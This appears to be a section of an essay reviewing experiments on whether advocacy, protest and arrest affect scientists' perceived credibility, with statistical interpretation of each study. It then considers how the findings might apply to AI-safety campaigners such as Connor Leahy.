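The most cited of these experiments is *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University. A nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans took part, according to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. They read a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a local television station. They then read one of six Facebook posts by him:

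- a recent finding about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere;
- the same kind of finding with the risks of climate change added;
- the pros and cons of two policies;
- a call for action that didn't specify the action;
- a call to limit emissions from power plants;
- a call to build more nuclear power plants.

Participants rated Wilson's credibility and motives, and how much they trusted climate scientists or weathercasters in general. Only the post about nuclear power lowered his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* calls the loss slight. Kotcher and colleagues noted that just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants in 2014, the year of the experiment. They suggested that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power.

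The nuclear exception matters for Leahy because disagreement with a proposal can evidently lower people's opinion of the proposer's ability. Wilson's perceived competence fell along with his perceived trustworthiness, though a reader who dislikes nuclear power has no obvious reason to think that he knows less about the climate.

A co-author described some of the study's limits in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, published in The Conversation. Wilson never said anything openly partisan, and a Facebook post is easy to ignore. He was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more freedom to speak out. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

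Some of the same researchers then tested whether what a scientist proposes matters more than whether he proposes anything. In *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), 2,453 American adults read part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, climate change, marijuana or severe weather. One version only described the dangers. A second added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing, and a third added a controversial one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots. Participants rated Wilson from 1 to 8 on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society. The table gives the change in his average rating compared with the version that only described the dangers.

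| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal | How controversial readers found the latter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 | 3.64 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 | 3.51 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 | 3.25 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 | 3.20 |

Four of the eight changes were statistically significant: the loss over flu shots, both gains over severe weather, and the gain from the mild climate proposal. The more controversial readers found a controversial proposal, the worse Wilson's credibility fared, but with only four topics, that order would occur by chance one time in 24. Readers found the controversial flu and climate proposals almost equally controversial, yet only the flu proposal hurt Wilson's credibility. Beall and colleagues suspect that a compulsory injection felt more personal than the controversial severe weather proposal, which would limit building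 near the coast.

Readers of the flu shot proposal thought Wilson was less interested in serving the public and more driven by his political views. On every topic, readers rated him higher if they believed he wanted to serve the public and lower if they suspected him of self-promotion. Those who believed he wanted to persuade them did not rate him lower. The study did not randomly assign beliefs about his motives, so this part of it can't show that the suspicions caused the low ratings. The rating scale also had eight buttons but only seven labels, though this error was the same in every version.

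Advocacy can help a scientist's credibility when hardly anyone minds the proposal. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral version, while others read one in which he urged everyone to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers of the second version found him slightly more credible, by about 0.18 standard deviations, an estimate based on the sample size and the strength of the statistical result. This was mainly because they found him more sensitive and caring. They did not think he was more expert.

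An alarmed tone also seems to do little harm to a scientist's credibility with the public. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, showed 882 Americans blog posts in which a climate scientist was hopeful, neutral or "extremely scared" about the future. Neither emotion significantly lowered his credibility. The machine learning researchers who complained in 2022 about an emphasis on fear may judge such a tone more harshly.

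### Rallies, marches and arrests

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports the two most direct tests of activism. In both experiments, every participant read about two scientists, one of them an activist.

For the first experiment, in July 2024, 491 Americans read statements by two environmental scientists. The activist belonged to environmental groups, attended rallies and wrote to politicians. The other scientist wrote articles for the public and gave interviews. Readers rated both on a scale from 1 to 7, and the activist came out slightly less competent, with 5.44 against 5.65. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide such a gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

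standardised difference = (5.65 − 5.44) ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.15

A loss of 0.21 points is equivalent to 21 in every 100 readers taking off one point for activism and the other 79 taking off nothing. If the ratings follow a bell curve and one rating of each scientist is drawn at random, the activist's will be lower about 54 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

Nobody could detect a loss this small from a few colleagues' comments about someone, and most of the evidence about Leahy consists of such comments. The proposed experiment on machine learning researchers, with 215 people per version, would also be too small to detect it reliably and would need about 710 per version. Thürmer and colleagues needed fewer participants because each one rated both scientists.

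Readers also found the activist slightly more hypocritical, but not less moral or friendly, and they agreed with both statements about equally. Activism alone may not explain even the small loss of perceived competence, because the activist also described their research as closely aligned with their politics, while the other scientist claimed to be a "neutral expert". An activist who didn't mention that connection might have lost less.

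Thürmer and colleagues made the contrast much sharper in their second experiment, whose plan they published in advance. In September 2025, 636 Americans read about a scientist who organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block a railway. The comparison scientist taught, organised lectures and answered questions with evidence.

| Measure | Arrested activist | Academic | Standardised difference |
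|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of findings (0 to 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Hypocrisy (1 to 7) | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |

The paper's abstract describes the negative effects of activism as small, but by the usual rule of thumb the first three differences are medium-sized. With a difference of 0.63, a randomly drawn rating of the activist's expertise would be lower than a randomly drawn rating of the other scientist's about 67 percent of the time. Readers also had less confidence in the activist's findings, although they had no information about the quality of either scientist's research. Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people judge scientists' work less favorably because they campaign.

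Sympathy for activism reduced the penalty but did not remove it. Readers who described themselves as activists rated the arrested scientist's expertise 0.55 points lower than the academic's, compared with 0.97 points lower among other readers. The penalty was also smaller among people on the left and people who trusted science more.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In one version, only ordinary citizens took part. In the others, an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed or joined the protest. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted Fraser, and environmental scientists in general, as sources of information about climate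 change.

The evidence that joining was no worse for Fraser than endorsing was weak. The Bayes factor was 1.85, meaning the data were 1.85 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was some difference. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 65 percent confident that there was no difference. If anything, readers trusted Fraser a little more when he joined. For trust in environmental scientists in general, the Bayes factor was 38.42, which would raise the same person's confidence from 50 percent to about 97 percent.

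Many readers may not have paid attention to Fraser. When Dablander and colleagues asked participants to summarize how the article portrayed the protest, only 29 percent of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist's involvement. Every version of the article also included some scientific background, so a scientist's support may have added little.

Reactions to a real protest were more divided. For a 2018 study, Motta surveyed Americans shortly before and after the 2017 March for Science rallies. According to Thürmer and colleagues, liberals came to view scientists more favourably and conservatives less so. Dablander and colleagues add that attitudes to scientific research did not polarise in the same way. This resembles reclassification, although the survey asked about scientists as a group.

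### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict between Thürmer and colleagues and Dablander and colleagues comes from the different comparisons they made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers give a scientist 8 out of 10 if he stays out of politics, 7 if he endorses a protest and 7 if he joins one. Comparing the endorser with the joiner shows no loss, while comparing either with the uninvolved scientist shows a loss of one point. Dablander and colleagues could not make the second comparison for Fraser, because he didn't appear in the version without a scientist.

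An earlier experiment by Friedman (2024) shows the same thing. Friedman found that an arrested scientist was no less credible than scientists who engaged in public life in milder ways. Thürmer and colleagues reused Friedman's description of the arrested scientist and got a similar rating for the credibility of the findings, 6.71 compared with Friedman's 6.11. Unlike Friedman, they also tested an academic who did no campaigning, who scored 8.15. Friedman's participants were mostly left-leaning students, so the two samples are not strictly comparable.

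| Experiment | What the scientist did | Compared with | Effect on perceived credibility or competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Called for action on Facebook | Stating a finding | None, except a slight loss over nuclear power |
| Beall and colleagues | Proposed a law in a newspaper | Describing the danger | Between −0.27 and +0.20 standard deviations |
| Van Sebille and colleagues | Urged people to plant their gardens | A neutral article | About +0.18 |
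| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | Explaining science to the public | −0.15 |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | Organised protests and got arrested | Teaching and research | −0.63 |
| Friedman | Got arrested at a protest | Milder public engagement | No clear difference |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joined a march or blockade | Endorsing it | No clear difference |

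The choice of comparison can't explain the results of the Kotcher and Beall studies, because both included a version in which Wilson only gave information. But Wilson's methods were much milder. He wrote a post or an article, and people seem to accept this from a scientist unless they strongly dislike the proposal.

The damage done by the arrest itself is harder to measure. Thürmer and colleagues changed the comparison and the form of activism at the same time, so the increase from 0.15 to 0.63 could be due to either. They also changed the questions, from two about skill and capability to seven about expertise. The second experiment also included extra evidence of the academic's professional activity, such as the lecture series, which might raise anyone's expertise rating. An experiment could isolate the effect of the arrest by comparing an arrested activist, a law-abiding activist, a writer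 of newspaper articles and an ordinary academic, all with the same proposal.

### What climate scientists fear from their colleagues

The participants in these experiments were all members of the public, but Leahy's technical credibility depends on what other researchers think of him. Kotcher, who had worked at the National Academy of Sciences for four years, told Eos that scientific institutions put "a lot of normative pressure" on scientists to avoid anything resembling advocacy.

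In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) give the best account of that pressure. They analysed interviews with 47 climate scientists, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Six of the interviewees mainly worked on communicating the science. Interviewees worried about their reputation with the public, but their main concern was losing the trust of other scientists, because a scientist's peers decide whether the research is sound.

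Some interviewees feared that colleagues would suspect bias in a scientist's research, or object to a scientist speaking with authority on subjects outside his or her expertise. One interviewee recalled a senior researcher attacking a group of colleagues in public, without naming them, for wanting fame and not knowing what they were talking about. Others thought that scientists sometimes allege bias just to discredit people whose conclusions they dislike.

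Many of the younger interviewees wanted to do more advocacy but feared for their careers, and some planned to wait until they had a reputation for sound science. This suggests that an established record protects scientists who campaign, or at least that they believe it does. Leahy had only a short record by 2023.

The interviewees also found a doctorate convenient for telling experts from well-informed amateurs, though they struggled to distinguish between neighbouring fields. When an outsider in machine learning stops producing work that others can test, their credentials are the easiest thing left to check.

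These interviews are evidence of what scientists expect to happen, and scientists may overestimate the danger to their careers. Dablander and colleagues cite a global survey in which more scientists agreed than disagreed that scientists should do more advocacy and protest. Almost half said they would be willing to engage in civil disobedience. Average opinion may be a poor guide to the danger, though, because a single hostile reviewer or head of department can do a lot of harm to a career.

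Messling and colleagues also heard from one interviewee whose silence had led people to assume support for the other side. If that happens in AI too, a colleague who stops publishing and says nothing about risk is not a perfectly neutral comparison for a campaigner.

### How far the results carry over to AI

No one has repeated these experiments with machine learning researchers as participants or AI as the subject, so what follows is inference. The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its size. Someone like Leahy is likely to lose some standing with researchers who dislike his proposals if he campaigns, but the figures of 0.15 and 0.63 are not estimates of how much.

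Members of the public couldn't check the arrested scientist's findings, so they relied on what they knew about the scientist. Machine learning researchers can test Leahy's old work by downloading GPT-NeoX-20B and running it. The penalty for that work should therefore be smaller than the 0.54 penalty the public applied to the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings, and perhaps close to zero. Testing the model doesn't protect Leahy's reputation for present competence or for good judgement about risk.

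**The campaign is against the researchers' own field.** The scientists in the vignettes protested against oil drilling or plastic, and few of the people rating them are likely to have worked in those industries. The closest parallel to a campaign to ban superintelligence would be a climate scientist campaigning to outlaw climate modelling, and nobody has tested how other climate scientists would react to that. Campaigning against one's own field probably makes the credibility penalty larger, possibly by more than any other difference between these experiments and the AI case.

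**Experts disagree about the danger.** Someone who rejected Wilson's call for nuclear power could still accept what he said about carbon dioxide, because climate scientists broadly agree on it. Surveys of machine learning researchers have found no such agreement about AI risk. A researcher who rejects Leahy's proposal will often reject the technical claims behind it too, and may then conclude that he doesn't understand the technology. This should also increase his loss of credibility among researchers. The public could react differently, since polls have found that about two thirds of Americans favour a ban. They may see it as more like a tax rebate for solar panels than a compulsory flu shot.

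The vignettes described established scientists who were professors or had doctorates, and the activists had been researchers for a decade or more. An outsider has less evidence of ability to offset the campaigning, so the loss of credibility should be larger. But the academic in Thürmer's second experiment scored 6.24 out of 7 for expertise, which left room for a large drop. A researcher who never rated Leahy above 3 can't lower that rating by much.

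**The scientists in these experiments were also still doing research.** The arrested scientist protested in their spare time, and readers never had to decide whether they were still a scientist. That is the main question about a full-time campaigner. Leahy's overall loss of standing is therefore probably larger than any loss in these experiments, but part of it would come from his technical record getting old, as any record does, and not from his campaigning.

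Leahy's interviews and testimony are mild forms of campaigning, closer to Wilson's newspaper article than to blocking a railway. Joseph Miller's marches for PauseAI are closer to the rallies in Thürmer's first experiment. The penalty for both men should therefore be smaller than the arrest result suggests. Leahy's message may cancel some of this advantage. According to van Eck and van der Meer, an earlier experiment found that scientists' reputations suffer when they present a policy as an imperative. Leahy's call for a permanent ban leaves little room for other options.

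Participants in the experiments had only a paragraph or so to judge a scientist by, so one fact about protests could easily change their impression. People who worked with Leahy at EleutherAI know much more about him, so his campaign should affect their opinion of his ability less. A student entering the field in 2026 is more like the participants, and may hear about his campaign for a ban before hearing about GPT-Neo.
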